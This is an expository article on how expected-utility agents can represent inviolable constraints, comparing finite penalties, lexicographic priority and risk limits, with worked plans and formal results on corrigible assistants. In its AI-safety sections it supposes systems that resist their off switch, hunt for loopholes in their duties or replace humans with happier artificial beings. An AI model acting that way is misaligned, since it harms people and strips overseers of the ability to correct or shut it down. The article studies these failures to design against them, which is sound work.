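# Representing inviolable constraints in expected-utility maximizing agents

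## Expected utility and what an inviolable constraint demands

An expected-utility maximizer gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action whose utility is highest on average. Economists and philosophers treat this as the orthodox account of rational choice under risk, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often use it to model what a capable, goal-directed system would do. An inviolable constraint is a rule that an agent will not break for any gain, such as a rule against killing people or disabling its own off switch. Such constraints are hard to reconcile with expected-utility maximization, because an agent that puts everything on one scale will break any rule for a large enough gain.

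Designers have three main ways to represent an inviolable constraint. A penalty representation keeps a single utility scale and subtracts a large finite amount for each outcome or act in which the agent breaks the constraint. Under a lexicographic priority, the agent compares its options on violations first and considers everything else only to break exact ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. In constrained optimization, the agent's goal stays the same, but it maximizes only over actions or policies that meet a stated limit.

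### Lotteries and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preference as a comparative attitude. An agent prefers X to Y if it finds X more desirable or choiceworthy, weakly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good, and is indifferent if it finds each at least as good as the other. Under risk, an agent usually chooses a lottery rather than a single outcome. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. For example, someone who boards a plane may arrive on time, arrive late or, with a very small probability, never arrive.

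Lotteries can also be used to measure how strong a preference is. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ordering doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, suggested offering the traveller a ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjusting the probability until the traveller is indifferent between the ticket and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This is also the ticket's expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75).

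The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. On either scale, the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff is a third of the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok. This ratio determines which gambles a traveller will take. A traveller who already holds the Bangkok trip will gamble it for Cardiff, at the risk of Amsterdam, whenever the odds of getting Cardiff are better than three to one. Utilities therefore set an exchange rate between outcomes, and this is what makes inviolable constraints hard to represent.

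### Four axioms and a theorem

The holiday example doesn't show that a sensible agent has to rank lotteries by their averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern addressed this gap in 1944 with four conditions on preference, now usually called axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends all four as requirements of rationality and introduces each with an example of an ordinary person who violates it.

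| Axiom | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | A person who cannot compare an apple with an orange: no preference, but no indifference either. |
| Transitivity | Whoever weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z weakly prefers X to Z. | A coffee drinker who is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. |
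| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. | A person who prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y. | A person who would like two candy bars rather than one, but will not run any chance of sudden death to get the second. |

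Completeness rules out being unable to compare two options, which is different from being indifferent between them. The usual test is to add a small bonus to one option. If the bonus is a penny, someone who was indifferent now takes the option with the penny, while someone who could not compare the two still cannot. How demanding the axiom is depends on what preference is. If preference is only a disposition to choose, agents satisfy completeness automatically, because they have to choose one option or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains choices, and on that view an agent may have no judgment about how two options compare.

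These preferences violate independence. Suppose we replace each option in the first pair, the sure million and the even chance of three million, with a lottery that gives that option with probability two thirds and nothing otherwise. The sure million becomes a two-in-three chance of a million, and the even chance becomes a one-in-three chance of three million. These are the options in the second pair. Because both were mixed with the same chance of nothing, independence requires the preference to stay the same, but it reverses. Maurice Allais made a pattern of this kind famous in the 1950s. Many people show it without seeming irrational, so independence is open to dispute as a rule for human beings.

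Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to the numbers. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, which gives each outcome a real number, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high, where

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

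and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the outcomes O₁ to Oₙ. The function is unique up to its zero point and its unit: one can multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same amount to all of them, and the preferences come out unchanged. A utility of −1,000 therefore means nothing on its own. Whether it is a catastrophe or a nuisance depends on the other gaps on the scale.

The theorem holds in both directions, and the less famous one matters more for AI. Philosophers mostly use it to show that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function represents them, whether or not the agent ever computes a number. Engineers tend to start with the number. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a common working assumption is that a designer can express any goal as maximizing a single expected total. An agent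 that maximizes the expectation of one real number automatically satisfies all four axioms, including continuity, whatever the designer intended the number to represent.

### The price of a violation

Continuity is where an inviolable constraint runs into difficulty. Let V be a violation, S the way things stand, and G some improvement on S, so that u(V) < u(S) < u(G). The agent can stay at S, or take a gamble with probability p of V and 1 − p of G. The gamble has the higher expected utility whenever

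p < (u(G) − u(S)) / (u(G) − u(V)).

Both differences on the right are positive and finite, so the threshold is always above zero. Suppose that G is one unit better than S, and V is a million units worse than S. The agent will then accept any risk of violation below one in 1,000,001 to gain that one unit. A better G raises the threshold and a worse V lowers it, but no real value of V makes it zero. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* says that, on the harshest reading of the axiom, an agent unwilling to give up even a small chance of X to get Y instead of Z may not count as preferring Y to Z at all, though the post treats the axiom as less limiting than that sounds.

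The theorem guarantees only that the agent will accept some risk of violation in exchange for a better outcome. If utility has no upper bound, a good enough outcome will also outweigh a certain violation. If utility is bounded above, a designer can set u(V) so low that no outcome makes up for a certain violation, and the agent will never choose one. It will still accept some chance of violation for a slightly better result. Setting u(V) to minus infinity does not help. Minus infinity is not a real number, so the theorem no longer applies, and an agent that averaged it in anyway would rate a one-in-a-billion chance of violation exactly as low as a certain one, leaving it no reason to prefer the safer of the two.

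One can reply that this is simply what caring about several things looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who say no chance of death, however slight, is worth $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a minuscule chance of death. The example makes it hard to believe that ordinary people treat their own survival as an inviolable constraint, but it does not settle whether a designer should want a machine to have one.

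*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states a strict version of the demand. It designates one outcome as critically unsafe and adds an axiom, "Safety First", that ranks any lottery with a chance of that outcome, however small, below every lottery whose outcomes are all safe. An agent can meet this demand and keep completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, the axiom that makes a single number sufficient to represent its preferences. A looser demand might tolerate some small risk of violation but insist that no amount of value can justify a larger one. Either way, the agent departs from plain expected-utility maximization. Gustafsson defends the axioms by arguing that agents who violate them can be made to pay for things they could have kept for free or, in the case of continuity, to do something close to that.

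### Why build such a constraint into an AI system

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives four reasons for putting absolute rules in a machine, all of them about safety. Someone might also want such rules because they believe that morality contains absolute rules, but the paper's argument does not rely on that belief.

An absolute rule can act as a failsafe when a system's goals are wrong. If an advanced system concludes that it ought to kill millions of innocent people, it is far more likely that the system is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from its makers' goals, than that it has correctly worked out what its makers would want. The conclusion itself is therefore a reason to want something that would stop the system.

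A system can be dangerous even if it makes no mistake about value. Resources that keep a hundred humans happy might one day support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier, and a system that maximized wellbeing could count replacing the humans as a great improvement. Its makers could try to teach it, falsely, that humans are worth more than any number of such beings. Barrington thinks this would backfire, because a capable learner may find evidence that the claim is false, and if it doesn't, it will draw other false conclusions from the claim. A system with a duty not to replace people can leave the humans alone while correctly believing that the artificial beings would be happier.

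Systems that learn by trial and error have to try acts that are not the best available, and some acts are too harmful to try even once. Banning those acts would barely reduce the system's performance, because they would almost never have turned out to be best.

Barrington's remaining reason is corrigibility, a system's readiness to let its makers correct it or shut it down. Earlier work tried to make a maximizer exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button, which has proved very hard. A system with a duty not to interfere with the button need not be indifferent, because it can follow that duty even if it prefers that nobody press the button.

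All four reasons depend heavily on how the rule is worded. Barrington grants that a system will have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties, and that a ban on killing would do little good if it left the system free to make people's lives so miserable that they killed themselves. For corrigibility in particular, the proposal replaces one hard problem with another, because somebody still has to specify the duty precisely and train it into the system. That may still be an improvement, since a few prohibitions are easier to write down than everything people care about.

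Developers already write rules of this kind. When Anthropic introduced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it would mostly explain its reasons to the models rather than give them specific rules. But it kept some bright lines, which it calls "hard constraints", for especially high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in. Anthropic thinks bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but can also go wrong in situations nobody anticipated. A written rule doesn't specify whether an agent that weighs risks represents it as a very large penalty, a priority ranked above everything else, or a cap on risk.

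### Three plans

The form matters even in a small case where an agent must choose one of three plans. Task value measures, on a single scale, everything the agent cares about apart from the constraint. It excludes any harm from a violation.

| Plan | Task value | Risk of violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | none |
| B | 12 | 0.1% |
| C | 100 | 5% |

Plan B does the task slightly better than plan A, with a small risk of violating the constraint. Plan C does it far better but violates the constraint one time in twenty.

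An agent that subtracts a penalty of 1,000 for a violation picks C, the riskiest plan, even though the penalty is ten times the largest task value on offer. An agent that maximizes task value subject to a 1% limit on the probability of violation picks B, provided that it cannot randomize between plans. An agent that gives lexicographic priority to avoiding violations picks A.

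## Large penalties and the price they put on a violation

An agent with a penalty representation gives each action the score

score = T − K·p

where T is the action's expected task value, p is the probability of a violation, and K is the penalty. This is ordinary expected utility, so a violation has a price. Each percentage point of risk costs the agent K/100 in task value, and it will run any risk that brings in more than that.

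### The break-even penalty

The three plans introduced above come out as follows. In the last column, plan C has a task value of 1,000 instead of 100.

| Plan | K = 1,000 | K = 2,000 | K = 5,000 | K = 5,000, C worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no risk) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B (0.1% risk) | 11 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| C (5% risk) | 50 | 0 | −150 | 750 |

At a penalty of 1,000, C is the best option by a wide margin, because a 5% risk of violation lowers its expected utility by only 50. At 2,000, A and B tie. At 5,000, the agent picks A, and an observer could not tell it from an agent with an absolute rule. But if C becomes ten times as valuable and its risk stays the same, the agent again accepts a 5% chance of a violation.

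The break-even penalty between two plans is the gain in task value divided by the increase in risk. For B against A it is 2 / 0.001 = 2,000, and for C against A it is 90 / 0.05 = 1,800. The agent gives up the 5% risk at a lower penalty than the 0.1% risk because C offers slightly less task value per unit of risk. It picks B when the penalty is between about 1,796 and 2,000. If C is worth 1,000, its break-even penalty against A rises to 990 / 0.05 = 19,800.

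Whether a penalty K is large enough depends on what the agent will be offered, which the designer has to estimate in advance. It also depends on the units of task value. If someone multiplies every task value by ten but forgets to multiply K, the penalty becomes a tenth as strong relative to those values.

### When a finite penalty is large enough

On a fixed list of options, a finite penalty can imitate an absolute constraint perfectly. The agent will always rank a safer option above a riskier one if

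K > (largest possible gain in task value) / (smallest nonzero difference in risk).

For the original three plans, this gives 90 / 0.001 = 90,000. That is far more than necessary, because any penalty above 2,000 makes the agent choose A, and no plan combines the largest gain with the smallest extra risk. The cruder condition is still useful because a designer might know the largest gain and the smallest extra risk without knowing every option.

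No finite penalty K meets the condition if task value has no upper bound, because the agent will accept a 5% risk of a violation whenever the gain exceeds K/20.

A large penalty also fails to make a constraint inviolable if risks can be arbitrarily small while gains stay the same size. With a penalty of 5,000, the agent turned down plan B's two extra units at a risk of 0.1%, but it would take them at any risk below 0.04%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but never to zero.

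A large enough penalty still deters arbitrarily small risks if the gains shrink in proportion. If the agent can randomize between A and C in any proportion, it can make the risk as close to zero as it likes, but its share of C's extra value shrinks equally. At a penalty of 5,000, plan A is still better than any such mixture. A finite penalty can fail when very small risks bring disproportionately large gains. For example, if running a risk of p adds 100√p to task value and the penalty is K, the agent's best choice is a risk of (50/K)². That risk is one in 10,000 at a penalty of 5,000 and one in a million at 50,000, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

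This helps to explain why Shakerinava and colleagues, who favour lexicographic rewards for safety, accept that a simpler, single-number reward may be enough for a specific task in a known and fixed environment. In such an environment, the designer can, at least in principle, work out the break-even penalty. The same reasoning does not extend to an agent that will meet options nobody has listed.

### Why an infinite penalty fails

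A designer might make the penalty K infinite to avoid the calculation. Plan A still scores 10, as long as zero times infinity counts as zero. Plans B and C both score minus infinity, so the agent picks A when it is available, as intended.

If A is unavailable, the agent is indifferent between B and C, although C is fifty times as likely to end in a violation. An agent that never has a completely safe option would have no basis for choosing among its options.

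An infinite penalty multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so the agent can't distinguish a small risk of violation from a large one. Shakerinava and colleagues preserve the probability by using pairs of numbers as utilities. The unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0), and each safe outcome gets (0, *u*), where *u* is its ordinary utility. The average of the first numbers is then minus the probability of a violation, and the agent compares those averages before anything else. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) describes another approach, which keeps a single objective but gives the less important goals infinitesimal weights. Both approaches give up real-valued utility and the continuity axiom.

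### Exact penalties

Optimization researchers have long replaced constraints with penalties because problems without constraints are often easier to solve. They call a penalty exact if some finite value of K gives the same solution as the constrained problem.

Whether a penalty is exact depends partly on its shape. Suppose the task is to make x as large as possible without exceeding 1. If the penalty is K per unit of excess, the best choice is exactly x = 1 for any K above 1. That threshold is the constraint's shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier. If the penalty is K times the square of the excess, the best choice is x = 1 + 1/(2K), which is always over the limit, because the penalty for a tiny excess is almost zero. Expected utility is linear in probability, so a penalty on the risk of a violation has the better, linear shape.

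The most precise results concern linear programs, in which the objectives and the constraints are all linear. To turn a ranked list of objectives into a single one, the usual method gives each a power of some large number N, with the highest power for the most important objective. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, credit earlier work on this method, including Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, where "preemptive" means lexicographic. A large enough N gives exactly the same set of best solutions as the lexicographic ranking. In the earlier results, the required N depended on where the constraints' limits were set. Sugishita and Carvalho prove a bound that holds for any limits, provided that the coefficients are whole numbers:

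N ≥ 3 × (largest subdeterminant of the constraint matrix) × (largest sum of coefficients in any objective),

taking all sizes without their signs. A subdeterminant is the determinant of a square block of the matrix. For problems restricted to whole-number solutions, they multiply the bound by the number of variables.

A finite weight is enough for a linear program, even though the program usually has infinitely many options, some of them almost identical in risk. The proof uses directions of improvement. From any point that is not the lexicographic best, there is an improving direction whose entries are whole numbers of limited size. Along that direction, the most important objective that changes must change by at least one unit, while the less important ones can change only by a bounded amount. The required weight is therefore again based on the largest gain divided by the smallest difference.

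Much smaller weights sometimes work in practice. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) used N = 2, and this still gave the lexicographic solution on every test problem that the solver finished within its time limit.

Sugishita and Carvalho also show how exactness can fail. They study problems with a leader, who chooses first, and a follower, who responds. In one of their counterexamples, the leader chooses a number u and wants it to be as low as possible. The follower then picks the smallest v that is at least u and at least −1. The constraint requires that v not be negative, so the leader's best permitted choice is u = 0. If the constraint is replaced with a penalty of M for each unit by which v falls below zero, the total penalty never exceeds M, because v never drops below −1. The leader can then gain without limit by lowering u, however large a finite M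 is. An earlier published theorem failed to rule out this case because it did not require the penalized problem to have a bounded solution. *The Multi-Objective Polynomial Optimization* (2021) similarly finds that when the set of options is unbounded, there may be no weights that keep the combined objective bounded.

In another counterexample, no solution satisfies the constraint. However large the penalty is, the penalized version still has a best solution, which violates the constraint. This could matter a good deal for an AI system, because when every option is forbidden, an agent with a penalty still takes the one that scores best instead of stopping.

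### Penalties for failures that come later

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties for agents that make a long series of choices and discount later rewards, meaning they count them for less than earlier ones. The paper assumes that rewards are bounded, that every action has a single predictable result, and that failure arrives within a fixed time once it has become unavoidable. It proves that when the penalty is above some finite threshold, every optimal controller is safe whenever safety is possible, and performs its task as well as any safe controller can. Raising the penalty further preserves this result, but can make an optimal controller harder for a learning algorithm to find.

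The threshold can be much larger than the rewards. One example is a robot on a shelf, which loses reward while it moves on the shelf and gains reward while it falls. The penalty for hitting the ground comes only at the end of the fall, so discounting weakens it. With the example's settings and a discount time of one unit, the penalty has to exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts five.

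In another example, a satellite has to stay near a target position. If it earns a reward of 1 only when it rests exactly at the target, any penalty above zero is enough to enforce the constraint. If it earns the reward whenever it is close, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can now collect reward on a path that ends in a crash. A slightly careless description of the task therefore greatly increases the penalty needed to enforce the same constraint.

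*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves a similar result by treating unsafe states as states the agent can't leave, where it receives a penalty of C at every step. The agent always acts safely if C is large enough that the best return from an unsafe action is lower than the worst return from staying safe.

These guarantees depend on the agent having a risk-free option. When random disturbances rule that out, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm the agent's performance, and they suggest limiting risk instead. They also show that a penalty cannot in general replace a risk limit above zero, because even at the right penalty some of the best-scoring policies exceed the limit.

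### Nayebi's weight gaps

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses large weights to build an assistant that lets people switch it off. In the basic version, the assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either approve the action or shut the assistant down. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms, whose weights decrease from α₁ to α₅.

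| Weight | What the term rewards | Range |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Waiting for the human's decision | −1 or +1 |
| α₂ | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 |
| α₃ | Sending only true messages | −1 or +1 |
| α₄ | Having little effect on how well other goals could be met | −1 to 0 |
| α₅ | Doing the task | −B to B |

Nayebi describes the combination as lexicographic, but the assistant adds the terms together with finite weights, so this is a penalty representation. The safety terms dominate because of three conditions, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

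α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / c)·α₅

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. The last condition is the sufficient-penalty rule again, with 2B as the most that task value can vary and c as the smallest difference in impact. The others follow the same logic. For the first condition, waiting instead of acting raises the assistant's deference term by 2. In the worst case, it also lowers the truthfulness term by 2, the impact term by 1 and the task term by 2B. Waiting still has higher utility if 2α₁ is greater than 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, and halving both sides gives the condition.

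Given these gaps, Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids any impact penalty, and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof requires that task utility be bounded and that the assistant be able to wait and to send a truthful message with no impact. Waiting is easy to guarantee because it is an action the assistant takes rather than an outcome it can only make more or less likely.

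The impact term is more fragile because it measures changes in what the assistant expects, and those changes can be arbitrarily small. Nayebi assumes that the impact penalty takes only finitely many values, so a smallest one exists, but it could still be tiny. If c is a thousandth, α₄ has to be more than 2,000 times B·α₅.

A real system would have to learn these terms, and would do so imperfectly. Nayebi shows that in a single round the probability of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned utility and in the assistant's planning, and shrinks as the weight gaps widen. A designer still can't simply raise the weights, because the relevant error is the error in the weighted total, where a mistake in the deference term is multiplied by α₁. Raising α₁ to protect deference therefore also enlarges that mistake relative to the smaller margins that protect truthfulness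 and low impact.

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. A choice now can change the rewards in every later round, so the safety margins have to outweigh those effects too. If γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward for each round of delay, every margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. Nayebi notes that raising α₁ alone cannot meet this condition once γ reaches one half, and suggests clipping the rewards.

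Together, the conditions are stricter than that. With g = 2γ/(1 − γ), the margins require α₂, α₃ and α₄ each to exceed g times the sum of the weights, and α₁ to exceed 2g times that sum. These four weights cannot add up to more than the sum of all the weights, so 5g must be less than 1, and γ must be below 1/11. Designers commonly use discount factors above 0.9. Even when γ is below 1/11, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than elevenfold with each additional round. Nayebi's single-round theorem is a sound example of a sufficient penalty, but the theorem for many rounds covers only agents that care very little about the future.

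### Is a large penalty a false belief?

Barrington objects to protecting people by teaching a system a false view of their worth. A designer could try to keep the system from discovering the truth by making it almost certain of the false claim, but the system would then adopt other false beliefs to explain why humans are worth more than any number of happier beings. It might conclude that human DNA is what gives them this worth, and could then decide to replace humans with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings.

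A penalty of 5,000 need not be the same trick, even if a violation isn't really 5,000 times as bad as losing one unit of task value. The penalty can describe which trades the agent will make rather than what it believes. An agent can correctly believe that a particular violation would do little harm and still subtract 5,000 for it. No observation can refute that preference, and it doesn't lead the agent to false conclusions about DNA.

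The objection does apply to an agent that treats its utilities as estimates, such as one that tries to learn what people want by watching them. For that agent, a penalty of 5,000 implies that people would give up 50 units of task value to avoid one percentage point of risk. If it sees them take similar risks for much smaller gains, it has evidence that the penalty is too high. A designer who prevents it from learning this risks the problem Barrington describes, because the agent may conclude that people are just as cautious about everything else.

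Even as a pure preference, a very large penalty affects more than the cases it was meant for. With a penalty of a billion, the agent would give up all ten units of plan A's task value to reduce the risk of a violation by just over one in a hundred million. A designer who sets the penalty that high to guard against one rare, enormous temptation also gets an agent that sacrifices useful work to avoid negligible risks.

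## Lexicographic priority and the failure of continuity

An agent with a lexicographic priority can use the pairs of numbers described above, which it never adds together. Each outcome has a violation score, which is −1 if the agent breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and a task value. A lottery then has the expected pair

(−p, T)

where p is the probability of a violation and T is the expected task value. The second numbers matter only if the first are exactly equal.

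The three plans become A = (0, 10), B = (−0.001, 12) and C = (−0.05, 100). The agent ranks A above B and B above C, and would do so even if C's second component were a billion. If A is unavailable, it picks B.

Economists used this structure long before anyone applied it to AI. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe John Chipman's model of an investor who minimizes the probability of ruin and maximizes expected wealth only among portfolios equally likely to end in ruin. They add that a lexicographic utility can represent any preference that depends on whether a constraint is met.

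### How continuity fails

The agent prefers a good safe outcome G = (0, 100) to a modest safe outcome S = (0, 10), and prefers S to a violation V = (−1, 0). Continuity then requires that some gamble between G and V be better than S.

A gamble that gives G with probability q, and V otherwise, has the expected pair

(−(1 − q), 100q).

If q is below 1, the gamble's first number is below zero. The first number for S is zero, so the agent prefers S, whether q is 0.5 or 0.999999. Making G more valuable doesn't help, because that changes only the second number, which the agent compares only when the first numbers are equal. When q reaches 1, the gamble is just G, and it jumps from below S to above it. An ordinary expected utility can't jump like this, because it changes smoothly with q.

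Continuity also requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three options be worse than the middle one. This requirement holds for G, S and V, since every such gamble is worse than S, but it fails for some other options. If plan D has the same 5% risk as plan C but a task value of only 10, the agent prefers A to C and C to D. A gamble that gives A one time in a million and D otherwise lowers the risk of a violation from 5% to 4.999995%, so the agent prefers it to C, even though its task value is 90 units lower. A much smaller chance of A would have the same effect.

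Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, shows that the two halves of continuity are equivalent for any agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and independent. If such an agent refuses every small risk in one choice, it will also give up a fixed amount of value for an arbitrarily small reduction in risk in some other choice.

### Why the other three axioms survive

Completeness holds because the agent can compare any two pairs of real numbers. If the first numbers differ, they determine the ranking. If they are equal, the second numbers determine it, and if those are equal too, the agent is indifferent.

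To show transitivity, suppose that the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Then X's first number is at least as high as Y's, and Y's is at least as high as Z's. If either inequality is strict, X has a higher first number than Z, so the agent prefers X to Z. If all three first numbers are equal, X's second number is at least as high as Y's, and Y's is at least as high as Z's, so the agent weakly prefers X to Z.

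Independence takes one line of algebra. Mix X with a third lottery W, so that the agent gets X with probability q and W otherwise, and do the same with Y. The difference between the two expected pairs is

[qX + (1 − q)W] − [qY + (1 − q)W] = q(X − Y).

The third lottery cancels, leaving the original difference multiplied by a positive number. This multiplication can't change which of the two numbers is the first to differ, or in which direction. For example, mixing A and B each with an even chance of C gives (−0.025, 55) and (−0.0255, 56). The difference between A and B was (0.001, −2), and the difference between the mixtures is half that, so A's mixture still ranks higher.

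### Hausner's and Fishburn's theorems

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that lexicographic priority is essentially the only way to violate continuity while keeping the other axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, then a list of utilities represents them, and the agent compares lists of expected utilities lexicographically. Conversely, any agent that chooses this way satisfies the three axioms. Adding continuity reduces the list to a single utility, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

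Blume and colleagues sketch a proof for a finite set of outcomes. They treat each lottery as a point in space and collect all the directions that lead from a worse lottery to a better one. Because of independence, these directions form a cone, and the whole cone lies on one side of some plane through its tip. That plane defines the first utility, which rises or stays level in every direction of improvement. If some improvements lie in the plane, the first utility doesn't change along them, and repeating the procedure inside the plane gives a second utility, and so on. Each round has one fewer dimension, so the process must stop. With n outcomes, the list needs at most n − 1 utilities. For G, S and V that means two, and a lexicographic constraint uses both.

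With infinitely many outcomes, the list of utilities may never end. For example, someone might compare gambles first by the chance of the longest life on offer, then by the chance of the next longest, and so on, with no limit on how long a life can be. Each extra year is infinitely more important than the one before, and no finite list captures that. According to Nakamura, Hausner's method covers such cases but does not show how many levels a particular agent needs.

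Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the list directly from the gaps between better and worse options, sorting the gaps into classes that become the levels of the hierarchy. By the test in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017), one gap is infinitely larger than another exactly when any chance of closing the first, however small, outweighs an almost certain chance of closing the second. By this test, the gap between S and V is infinitely larger than the gap between G and S, so the two gaps belong on different levels.

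The numbers in the list are less fixed than those of an ordinary utility function. Besides changing the zero points and units, a designer can add any multiple of the first number to the second without changing any preference, because the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. Subtracting 1 or 1,000 from the task value for each violation therefore doesn't change the agent's behavior.

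### Why one number cannot reproduce the ordering

Because these preferences violate continuity, no expected utility can represent them. A stronger result, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, is that no real-valued function of any kind can.

Suppose such a function existed. For every risk below 1, pick two lotteries with that risk, one with more task value than the other. The function must give the better one a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers, and every such gap contains a fraction. Gaps for different risks can't overlap, because every lottery at a lower risk ranks above every lottery at a higher one. Each risk would therefore have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

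This impossibility applies to ranking all lotteries at all levels of risk. With a finite list of options, a designer can always number them from worst to best or use a large enough penalty. Debreu's argument therefore matters for an agent that has to keep its priorities in problems nobody has seen yet, but a designer who only needs the right choice in one known problem can ignore it.

Another way to write the same preferences is to use a single number that isn't real. Let H be an infinite number, larger than every real number, that still obeys ordinary algebra, so that half of H is less than H. The agent then maximizes

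T − H·p.

Plan B loses 0.001H and plan C loses 0.05H, so B is better, as it should be. Dividing all utilities by H gives an equivalent version in which a violation loses an ordinary amount of utility and task value is infinitesimal. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) sets out the postulates a person would have to accept to maximize expectations of this kind.

Infinite utilities don't have to bring back the paradoxes of unbounded utility because, as *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* points out, one outcome can be infinitely better than others and still be the best there is. However, the notation is equivalent to the pairs only if probabilities are real numbers. If the agent could give a violation an infinitesimal probability of 5/H, the expected loss would be 5, and the agent would accept that risk for six units of task value.

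### From one choice to a sequence

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to agents that make a series of choices. They start from the Safety First axiom, which ranks complete safety above any risk at all. The axiom doesn't directly cover choices between two risky lotteries, but independence extends it to them.

To see how, compare a 4% risk with a 5% risk. The 5% lottery is equivalent to a 4% chance of a violation and a 96% chance of a second lottery, which ends in a violation one time in 96. The 4% lottery is a 4% chance of a violation and a 96% chance of something safe. Both lotteries share the 4% chance of a violation, so independence requires the agent to ignore it and compare what is left. Only the 4% lottery's remainder is safe, so Safety First requires the agent to prefer it. An agent that insists on zero risk over a tiny risk must therefore also insist on 4% over 5%,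 and on 5% over 5.0001%, whatever the difference in task value.

The paper assumes that continuity still holds among safe lotteries, so one number is enough to rank them, and the whole utility needs exactly two numbers.

For sequences, the paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In each state the agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state and of any events depend only on that state and action. Under one further axiom, memorylessness, an event either leaves the agent's ranking of possible futures unchanged or makes the agent indifferent between all of them. An agent with this property doesn't track the risks it has already taken, so it won't become bolder after a cautious start.

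From these axioms the paper derives a rule for scoring a sequence from its first event and the rest. If the first event is safe and doesn't end the sequence, then

violation score = violation score of the rest

task score = (1 + violation score of the rest) × r + γ × (task score of the rest)

where r is the event's reward and γ is a multiplier that works like a discount factor. One plus the violation score is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe. Suppose that the first event brings a reward of 10, and that the rest has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing 30 more. With no discounting, the task score is 0.9 × 10 + 27 = 36, which is a 90% chance of 40 and a 10% chance of nothing. A violation thus cancels the reward that the agent earned before it.

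The axioms imply that the violation score has no discount multiplier, so a violation a hundred steps from now is as bad as one now. Discounting therefore can't weaken the constraint the way it weakened the penalty for the robot that fell from a shelf.

A drawback is that once the unsafe event has happened, the agent is indifferent between all possible futures, including those in which it breaks the constraint again. A designer who wants the agent to remain careful after one failure has to count violations instead. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes such an agent, which first minimizes the expected number of norm violations, then considers a second class of norms, and maximizes reward last.

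Giving up continuity makes planning only a little harder. In a finite Markov decision process with an ordinary reward, there is always a policy that is best from every starting state and is both stationary (the action depends only on the current state) and deterministic (the agent never needs to randomize). Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this also holds for lexicographic rewards. Their proof suggests a way to find the policy. One can first compute how safe each action can be and, in every state, delete all but the safest actions, then solve the remaining problem for task reward alone.

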